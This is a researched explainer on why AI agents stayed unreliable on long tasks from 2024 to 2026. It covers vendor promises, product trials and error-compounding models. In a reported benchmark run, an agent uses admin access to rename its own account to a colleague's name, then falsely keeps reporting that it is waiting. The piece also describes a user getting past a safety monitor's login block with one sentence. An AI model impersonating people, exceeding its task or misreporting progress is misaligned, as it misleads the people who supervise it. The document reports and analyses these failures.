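# Why AI agents stayed unreliable on long tasks during the industry's push toward agents, 2024 to 2026

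## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again, until the task ends. Agents include coding assistants that edit and test programs on their own, and systems that fill in web forms or handle customers' requests. From 2024 on, AI companies promised agents that would carry out long jobs with little supervision, but outside coding, most products fell short.

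### A run that failed

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of test tasks in an imaginary software company with a code host, shared files, a project planner and a chat service. Other language models play the staff, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the published attempts action by action. In that attempt, Amazon Nova Pro, a model from late 2024, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat for the location of a code repository (the stored files of a software project), then copy the repository and start a server.

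The agent had an administrator's account in the chat. It opened the page for managing users with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the staff directory listed two people of that name. The agent then guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki and ran two web searches, all without success. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. When the attempt ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

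Xu and colleagues briefly mention the episode as a case of an agent inventing a shortcut around the hard part of a task. They say the agent renamed another user, but the published log shows that it renamed itself. Wang and colleagues observe that no single step in the episode is a familiar kind of model error, and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. The text the model received included both the duplicate name in the directory and Mike Chen's name at the head of the conversation, but the agent acted on neither. The same pattern recurs in most of the 95 other failures that Wang and colleagues studied.

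Nova Pro was a weak agent even for its time. It completed 1.7% of the benchmark's 175 tasks, compared with 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested. The episode illustrates how an agent works, but it doesn't show what agents can do in late 2026.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send a message by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as click a button or run a command. Other software then executes the request.

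Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the software executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message with no tool call. A system without such a loop answers once and stops, so *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes it as a text generator, not an agent.

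The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, keeps notes, builds the model's input and controls when to stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also controls when to check the work and how to recover from failures. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the harness can change the result considerably. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another that divided the work among several agents, even though the second also used another model, o3-mini.

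The harness partly caused the 81 turns of waiting. Each time the model wrote that it was waiting, the harness prompted it to continue, until the budget ran out. In Codex, a message without a tool call hands control back to the user, so the same model would probably have stopped at its first "waiting" message. The job would still have been unfinished, but a person could have noticed. Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness call for help after a set number of identical waiting turns, which would have a similar effect.

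The prompt keeps growing because the harness sends the history back to the model each time. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, including both the input and the reply. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are fragments of words. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Bolin explains that Codex compacts the conversation when it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter version. The model loses any detail left out of that version unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.

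A large context window is different from a long task, though people often confuse the two. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the size of the window as a property of the model and the length of the task as a property of the task. A harness can let a model with a small window work through a long task by summarising earlier steps as it goes, though the summaries may leave out something important.

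A step is one turn of the loop, meaning one action and its result. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its steps. Anthropic calls a run a trial, Chen and colleagues call it an episode, and Xu and colleagues count each call to the model as a step.

### Three meanings of "long"

When an agent is said to handle "long" tasks, "long" may refer to the number of steps, the time the agent takes, or the time a person would need for the same work. These measures can differ widely. The Alex Turner run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. Nobody measured how long a person would take to do that task, though Xu and colleagues say their tasks take people anywhere from ten minutes to several hours.

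Research on how errors accumulate and where in a run they enter counts steps, but failures inflate the count. The Alex Turner run took 98 actions, or 17 without the waiting. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the length a task requires from the actual length of a run, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

Company announcements more often use elapsed time. For example, Anthropic describes a harness that built complete applications over coding sessions of several hours. Elapsed time is also the natural measure for public experiments in which agents played a game or ran a shop for weeks. It is the easiest of the three to observe but the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how fast the model runs and includes time the agent spends stuck or waiting for a reply.

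The best-known measurements of progress come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from people who did the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR (2026) explains that a time horizon of five hours describes the amount of human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone, as readers often assume. An agent that succeeds is usually much faster than the person. At the 50% level, it also fails on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

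None of the three measures fully captures what makes a task hard to finish. Filling in 500 unrelated spreadsheet cells takes many steps, but a mistake in one cell leaves the other 499 intact. The job with Alex Turner takes far fewer steps, but each depends on the one before. The agent cannot start the server without the repository, copy the repository without its address, or get the address without reaching the right person. A long-horizon task, in the sense that matters for reliability, is one whose success depends on keeping track of state and recovering from mistakes over many dependent steps. Wang and colleagues use a similar definition. Chen and colleagues use a simpler one, the number of sequential decisions a task requires, which is easier to count but would rank the spreadsheet as a longer task than the server job.

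### Capability and reliability

Suppose an agent books the right flight nine times in ten. It is clearly capable of booking flights, but a travel desk that handles fifty bookings a day would end up with about five wrong tickets. Nobody could tell beforehand which five would be wrong, so the desk could use the agent only as an assistant, with a member of staff checking all fifty bookings.

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and some successful runs are enough to show it. Reliability is how dependably the agent does the task each time someone asks, including when conditions vary slightly. Anthropic makes the same distinction in how developers use a test. They first use it to find out whether the agent can do the task at all, and once the agent usually can, they keep the test to check whether it still does so reliably. Both uses require checking the state of the world at the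 end of the run, because a booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

We can therefore conclude very little from one run. The Alex Turner run does not show that Nova Pro was incapable of the task, because the agent might have gone straight to the right colleague on another attempt. A single success would have been equally weak evidence that the agent was reliable.

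An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents might both book 90% of trips correctly, but one fails at random while the other fails on every trip with a stopover, a tenth of all bookings, and on no others. The desk can work with the second agent by sending trips with stopovers to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. The first agent has a *p* of 0.9 on every trip, so it scores 0.64. The second always has a *p* of 1 or 0, so it scores 1, the maximum. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so this score is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

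Rabanser and colleagues call this property consistency, and it is one of four that they borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs under the same conditions turn out alike.
- **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when a customer words the request differently, a database returns its dates in another format, or a tool fails to respond.
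- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. With a predictable agent, the travel desk could check only the doubtful bookings.
- **Safety**, in their narrow sense, concerns whether the agent breaks the limits set for it and how much harm results. A misspelt seat request and the cancellation of another passenger's ticket are both failures, but they are not equally bad.

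The first two correspond to reliability as defined above. The other two affect how much supervision an unreliable agent needs. Rabanser and colleagues treat all four as independent of capability, so a less capable agent can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work, and a very capable one can be erratic.

### Three terms from training

Explanations of why agents stayed unreliable often involve how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it toward the behaviour that scored well. This requires a score for every attempt and usually a very large number of attempts.

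A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check automatically. Much of coding is verifiable because a developer can run the new code against a set of tests. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, so writing one is not a verifiable task.

The training signal is the information, in examples or scores, that determines which behaviour training strengthens. Chen and colleagues argue that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. The task with Alex Turner is verifiable, since a program can look for the repository and try the server. But a fail at the end of that run would count equally against all 98 actions and would not single out the message to the wrong colleague. If the agent had renamed its account and then found the right address by chance, the same check would have returned a pass.

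## What did companies promise from agents, and what did buyers get?

### The promises, March 2024 to February 2025

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", recall the relevant context at every step and fix its own mistakes. Cognition had also tried Devin on paid jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and Wu reported that it could do them.

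The $21 million Cognition had raised, in a round led by the investment firm Founders Fund, was a small part of the money going into autonomous software development. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investor, estimates that companies building fully autonomous software development received $8.2 billion in investment in 2024. Investors have reasons to describe a market as large, but the figure also excludes agents for other kinds of work.

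By the end of 2024 the promises had spread to office work in general. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, was selling Agentforce, a platform for building customer service, sales and marketing agents. At a launch on 17 December he put the market for "digital labor" in the trillions of dollars, according to ERP Today's *Salesforce*. Five weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that today's chief executives would probably be the last to manage only humans, Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025) reported. In the annual results that Salesforce (2025) published on 26 February, he called his company the best placed to lead customers through "the digital labor revolution". He told investors on the earnings call that Salesforce was going to deliver that revolution, CRN's *Salesforce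 Q4 2025 Earnings* reports.

OpenAI's leaders made the company's two best-known statements about agents in January 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that "we may see" agents "join the workforce" for the first time that year and materially change what companies produce. People who quote this line often overlook the "may". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more confident in Davos on 21 January. He expected ChatGPT to go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" in 2025, such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," he said, as quoted in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025).

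Some executives were more cautious. Mike Krieger, chief product officer of Anthropic, said in December 2024 that agents were at least a year away from being autonomous, according to Axios' *AI+ SF Summit* (2024).

Weil's promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can ask an agent to fill out a form and see whether it succeeds. Altman gave no figure for how much change would count as material, and Benioff didn't say when the revolution he promised would happen.

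### Devin on other people's projects

The first dispute about Devin was over the Upwork job. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, argued that Devin had not done what the client requested, and that the errors it fixed on camera were ones it had made. The person who posted the job later backed him, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. Few outsiders could test Devin until December 2024, when Cognition opened it to the public at $500 a month.

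*Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes a trial by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, who subscribed on the first day and gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin fully completed only the simplest task, which was to write a stand-in for a database connection so that tests could run without the real one. For another, it produced a usable draft that the engineer finished by hand. For the other eight, it produced either no working code or code that did not solve the problem, even after rounds of correction. The trial used $212 of credit.

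*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a longer trial at Answer.AI, a research company. Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The tasks break down as follows.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
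| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin's first job was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, guided the user through the permissions and delivered a working script in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. Devin failed at a task that sounds no harder, collecting an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, because it got stuck trying to extract the links from the page's code.

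In the worst failure, a tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, which Railway does not support. Devin spent more than a day on the task and invented features that Railway doesn't have. In another case, a tester spent several hours trying to steer Devin toward a working feature, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

Husain and colleagues could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. None of the nine tasks on existing code in their list succeeded, which may be a pattern but could also be chance. If three successes were spread at random over 20 tasks, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that none would be among those nine. For a buyer, as for the travel desk with its bookings, the unpredictability mattered as much as the failure rate.

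Cognition had published a score that fits these results well. In the launch post, Wu reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in open-source software. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, so this was a large advance, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. At that rate an agent would complete about four tasks in thirty, which matches the four full successes in the two trials combined. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and Cognition had nine months to improve the product. Still, the score would have given buyers a better idea of what to expect than the post's description of Devin.

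Four months after the first trial, the same engineer at Liquid AI had learned to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of a job, and to divide large functions into small ones that Devin could test separately (tuliren, 2025, *Thoughts on Devin after four months*). The company kept its subscription, but used Devin as an assistant that needed an engineer to plan the work and finish it.

### Operator and the shopping list

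OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, on 23 January 2025, two days after Weil spoke in Davos. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) offers it for repetitive tasks such as filling out forms and ordering groceries. In the announcement, the chief product officer of Instacart, a grocery delivery company and OpenAI partner, said that Operator made ordering groceries "incredibly easy". OpenAI also said that Operator had trouble with calendars and slideshows, and that it would hand control back to the user for passwords, payments and CAPTCHAs.

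The agent looked at screenshots and responded by clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that this let it use buttons and menus made for people, so websites did not need a special connection for software.

Researchers measure that skill with OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives written instructions and must carry out each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Linux. A program then scores the result. Epoch AI thinks even a perfect score would show only modest ability, because the tasks are realistic but simple. An agent could pass them all and still be unable to do an office job that takes days and involves other people.

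Early scores were low but rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind a computer-use agent released in October 2024, scored 22%, and Operator's model scored 38.1% three months later, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. At launch, Operator's model therefore failed more than three in five of these simple tasks. These figures are far too old to describe the agents of late 2026.

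The journalist Timothy B. Lee tried the grocery task in June 2025, after OpenAI had moved Operator to a stronger model, o3 (Lee, 2025, *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*). OpenAI's launch video had used a handwritten list of five items, while Lee used a picture of his own shopping template with 16 items marked. Operator read "(5)" after bananas as 15, left out the Cheerios and added several items he had not marked. After he corrected the list, Operator found the website of his nearest shop without trouble and put 13 of the 16 items in the cart.

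A second attempt went worse. The site logged Operator out partway through, and after Lee logged it back in, it began wrongly reporting that some products were not available for delivery. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, whereas Lee could order the same 16 items by hand in under four minutes. Two rival agents, Anthropic's and the Chinese product Manus, did even worse.

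### ChatGPT Agent and the drop-down menu

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, write long research reports, run code and edit files. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests more ambitious tasks than before, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or analysing three competitors and making a slide deck. It reports that the agent scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, where people score 71.3%. On an internal test of professional work, experts judged the agent's output as good as or better than a skilled person's in about half the cases. OpenAI warned that the agent's slides could look rudimentary.

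In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) describes repeating his shopping test the day after the agent launched. The agent read 15 of the 16 items correctly and found the right shop, but gave up at the login page after six minutes. A safety monitor had blocked the page because it was on the website of Kroger, the shop's parent company, which Lee had never mentioned. Lee got past the block by typing that he wanted to log in, and the agent then ordered the groceries. The monitor also interfered when he asked for a replacement light bulb from Amazon.

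The model had improved a great deal between June and July, but a safeguard in the harness stopped the second test. The safeguard was reasonable, since a malicious web page might try to trick an agent into giving away a password. Lee was at his computer, so he needed only one sentence to get past the block. A user who had left the agent to work alone would have come back to an empty cart.

In the best-known failure of the year, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying in vain to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website, according to Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, used the example to show how far the products fell short.

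The story comes from Artificial Corner's *My honest review of ChatGPT agent*, by a programmer who works on web automation, and the original is more favorable to the agent. The reviewer asked for homes in Marbella, Spain, priced between €100,000 and €400,000, with their details in a spreadsheet. The agent could not find the maximum price in the menu, and "after 14 minutes" the reviewer took over and set it by hand. That could mean 14 minutes on the menu or 14 minutes from the start of the job; elsewhere the reviewer mentions "several minutes" on a menu. The agent then went through 13 homes and exported the data, which the reviewer checked against the site and found accurate. The whole job took around 20 minutes. In another test, the agent picked ten restaurants and saved them to a Google Maps list with notes on their signature dishes. This took 23 minutes, and the agent needed help only with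 the login.

Newport leaves out the successful ending and the reviewer's generally favourable opinion, but his point about autonomy still holds. Without the reviewer, the agent might never have set the price, and the 13 correct rows would not exist. The reviewer drew the same practical lesson and told readers not to walk away from the computer expecting to find the job finished.

OpenAI had not offered a fully unattended product either. ChatGPT Agent asked for permission before purchases and required the user to watch while it sent emails. These checks limit the harm a mistake can do, but they also use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. That time was already small for a shopping list that takes four minutes by hand.

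### Manus and the complaints of early customers

Manus appeared in March 2025, and its promoters called it the first fully autonomous general agent. Within weeks, users had tested it and found its performance unreliable and its results questionable, according to the *Fortune* article *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025). The article does not describe the tasks they gave it.

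A more systematic study later in the year, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), reviewed how companies marketed 102 commercial agents, then asked 31 people to try representative tasks on Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious problems. Some arose because the agents' abilities differed from what people expected, and others because the agents were poor at judging their own progress and limits, a skill people need in a collaborator.

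The customer complaints in Lazzaro's article come from CB Insights, a market-research firm that surveyed more than 40 customers of various AI agents that month. Readers can easily mistake them for complaints about Manus. Nearly half of the customers named reliability as a problem, more than named any other. One described an agent that left information half processed and made things up. Others had trouble connecting agents to their existing systems or worried about security. The survey shows what went wrong for some early buyers, but it had too few respondents to show how common each problem was across the market. CB Insights also sells research to companies deciding what technology to buy.

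### What businesses had by the end of 2025

Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI*, reports that Salesforce had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals by February 2025, just over 3,000 of them paid, and 18,000 by December. A deal may cover only a small trial, however. Investors had hoped for faster adoption, and a Salesforce executive told Kell that he expected customers to move on from "dabbling and experimenting".

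Evidence of how well the agents worked came mostly from the companies that ran them. In February 2025 Salesforce reported that the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 conversations and resolved 84% of them, and that 2% of requests had to go to a person. Salesforce did not explain what happened in the remaining 14%, where some customers may have given up. By December a Salesforce executive acknowledged that the company had needed to learn a lot after the launch, because customers asked questions the agent couldn't answer and some replies took too long.

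A year after the first results, Salesforce (2026) announced that its products had delivered 2.4 billion "agentic work units". The number shows that customers used the software heavily, but it doesn't measure how many jobs an agent finished correctly.

The deployments that companies praised tended to be narrow. Capital One built an agent for car dealers that answers shoppers' questions and books test drives, and the bank says it is 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. The bank's head of AI told Kell that it had deliberately started with low-risk uses. The property company JLL had an agent that could adjust a building's temperature after a tenant complained. A mistake in either job does little harm and is easy to notice.

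Most organisations were not yet using agents in their real operations. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte that Kell cites, 11% of organisations said they were, and 30% said they were exploring agents. Deloitte advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they think they need help, but it would have little reason to understate adoption. Kell also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents could make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, but this is not evidence of what agents had done by 2025.

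### Coding agents, the exception

By then, agents were doing much better in software development. Newport, a severe critic of the promises made for 2025, calls Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "impressively adept" at programming problems with many steps, but complains that nothing equivalent arrived for other kinds of work. Even at companies whose main business wasn't software, software was where agents spread. PepsiCo used them in software testing, where they found gaps that its staff would have missed, and JLL's chief technology officer told Kell that her developers were spending more time managing agents and less writing code.

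Contrary Research reports that 84% of developers were using AI in their work in 2025 or planning to, but that figure covers even simple tools that suggest the next line of code. Deloitte's 11% is the share of organisations that had agents running in production. Together the figures support the claim that coding was well ahead, but they don't show by how much because they measure different things.

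Newport's verdict on the promises of early 2025, that "none of that ended up happening", is fair to the revolution Benioff promised, which had not arrived by the end of the year. It is too harsh on Altman, who said only that the first agents might join the workforce, as coding agents arguably did. Weil's forecast partly came true. By July ChatGPT could do the kinds of tasks he described, such as ordering groceries and saving a list of restaurants, but a person had to stay available.

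Executives still expected the rest of office work to follow. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called knowledge work "10 times messier" than engineering. In the same article, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, predicted that within a year assistants would run constantly in the background and people would trust them to make decisions and act for them.

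### How far businesses trusted agents in 2026

Such trust was still limited in August 2026, even for software. The technology news site VentureBeat asked people at businesses whether their agents may put changes into production without human approval if automated checks pass. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building systems to allow it within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the figure was 75% in July.

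The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were working toward it. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. If those 118 were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. The 19-point drop in trust since July would then be hard to explain by chance, provided the July sample was of similar size.

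But neither sample was random. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and a separate group answered each time. Plumb considers one difference between the groups. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% to 53%, but this cannot explain the drop. These decision-makers were more permissive than the average respondent in July, so a larger share of them should have raised the August figure. Support among decision-makers also fell, from 88% to 61%. The groups may still have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents.

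Plumb concludes that there was a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. The survey cannot show this because VentureBeat did not question the same organisations twice. Two measurements also cannot separate a lasting decline from one unusual month. The August answers give a rough picture of one group of interested readers. In that group, about a third of those with agents let some agents change live systems without a person's approval.

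Earlier failures help to explain the caution. In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI products before release said that, in the previous twelve months, at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. A single failure was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail.

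## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An agent can pass a company's tests and still fail on customers' longer jobs, because a longer job has more chances for error, and those chances add up quickly.

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes it about 90% of the time. Researchers call this effect error compounding.

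| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | below 0.01% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate *s* is *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps, which comes from solving *p*ⁿ = *s*. When the error rate *e* = 1 − *p* is small, ln(*p*) is about −*e*, so an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 / *e* steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lengthens the feasible task about tenfold.

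*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but lets it finish tasks ten times as long.

Cognition promised that Devin could handle tasks with thousands of decisions. By the same formula, an agent needs an error rate of no more than about one in 1,400 to have an even chance of getting 1,000 dependent decisions right. This assumes that the error rate stays constant, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that help them.

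### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of the formula predates the industry's push toward agents. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" during a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding to understand anything. An autoregressive model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

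LeCun let *e* be the probability that a new token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes this condition from his slide as "assuming independence of errors". In a post copied on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem. He thought a solution would require models that are just as fluent but not autoregressive.

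Most objections concern the idea that a model can never recover from a wrong token. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of error then rises and falls as the text grows. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and leaves the rest to experiment, especially for systems where a checker guides the model.

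Later models can have a very small *e*. Sinha and colleagues had models look up a list of numbers in a table and add them, and found the longest list that each model summed correctly at least 80% of the time. It was 120 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

LeCun is still right that any constant error rate *e* above zero ruins a long enough answer. But his argument doesn't give a value for *e*, so we can't use it to work out whether answers start to fail after a hundred tokens or a hundred million.

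### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results on 170 tasks, many of them in software. The steps in such a task are hard to count exactly, so Ord measured length by the time a person would need. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same at the beginning as at the end.

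Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life *h*, equal to its 50% time horizon. It completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by *h*. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't reliably do two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

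The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the measurements, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

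Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would therefore predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the human data also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

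In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, that allows the rate to change during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and declines if *k* is below 1. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

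A declining hazard rate raises an agent's predicted success on very long tasks and lowers it on very short ones. With *k* at 0.6, the agent would succeed on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard rate. But its 99% horizon would fall from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be three seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the curve with *k* does. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

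### Why a falling hazard rate may be an illusion

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that agents become steadier once they get past the early part of a task. METR's curve of success rate against task length compares different tasks, because its long tasks are not longer versions of its short ones.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on database tasks and ten hours on web design, and a test contains equal numbers of each. The agent will complete 47% of the one-hour tasks and 44% of the two-hour tasks. Its overall success rate hardly falls, even though the hazard rate for each type of task is constant. The agent fails almost every database task at both lengths, so nearly all its successes are in web design, where an extra hour makes little difference.

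Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao shows that even a hazard rate that rises within every task can produce the same curve, so researchers have to examine individual runs to find out what happens as a task goes on.

### Errors that the agent repairs

An error does no lasting harm if the agent notices and fixes it in time. If an agent makes errors at rate *e* per step and repairs a share *r* of them, its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and no repairs, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Repairing half of the errors raises that to 61%. Repairing 90% of them leaves a lasting error in one step in a thousand and raises the success rate to about 90%.

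Success still falls exponentially with length if both rates are constant, but much more slowly. A company can therefore help its agent finish longer tasks by preventing errors or by helping the agent catch them. A failing software test reveals an error immediately. The Alex Turner run also contained warning signs, but the agent ignored them.

Telling a model to check its work is not enough. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simpler version of their addition task, in which a model keeps a running total as it receives new numbers over many turns. They told the model to recheck the previous total before each addition. Google's Gemma 3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks filled their context windows, and accuracy collapsed sooner. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, barely improved. They often failed at the check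 and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed the addition task so that models needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a table that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

When they didn't write out their reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn was clearly falling, because a model that stayed at 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69.

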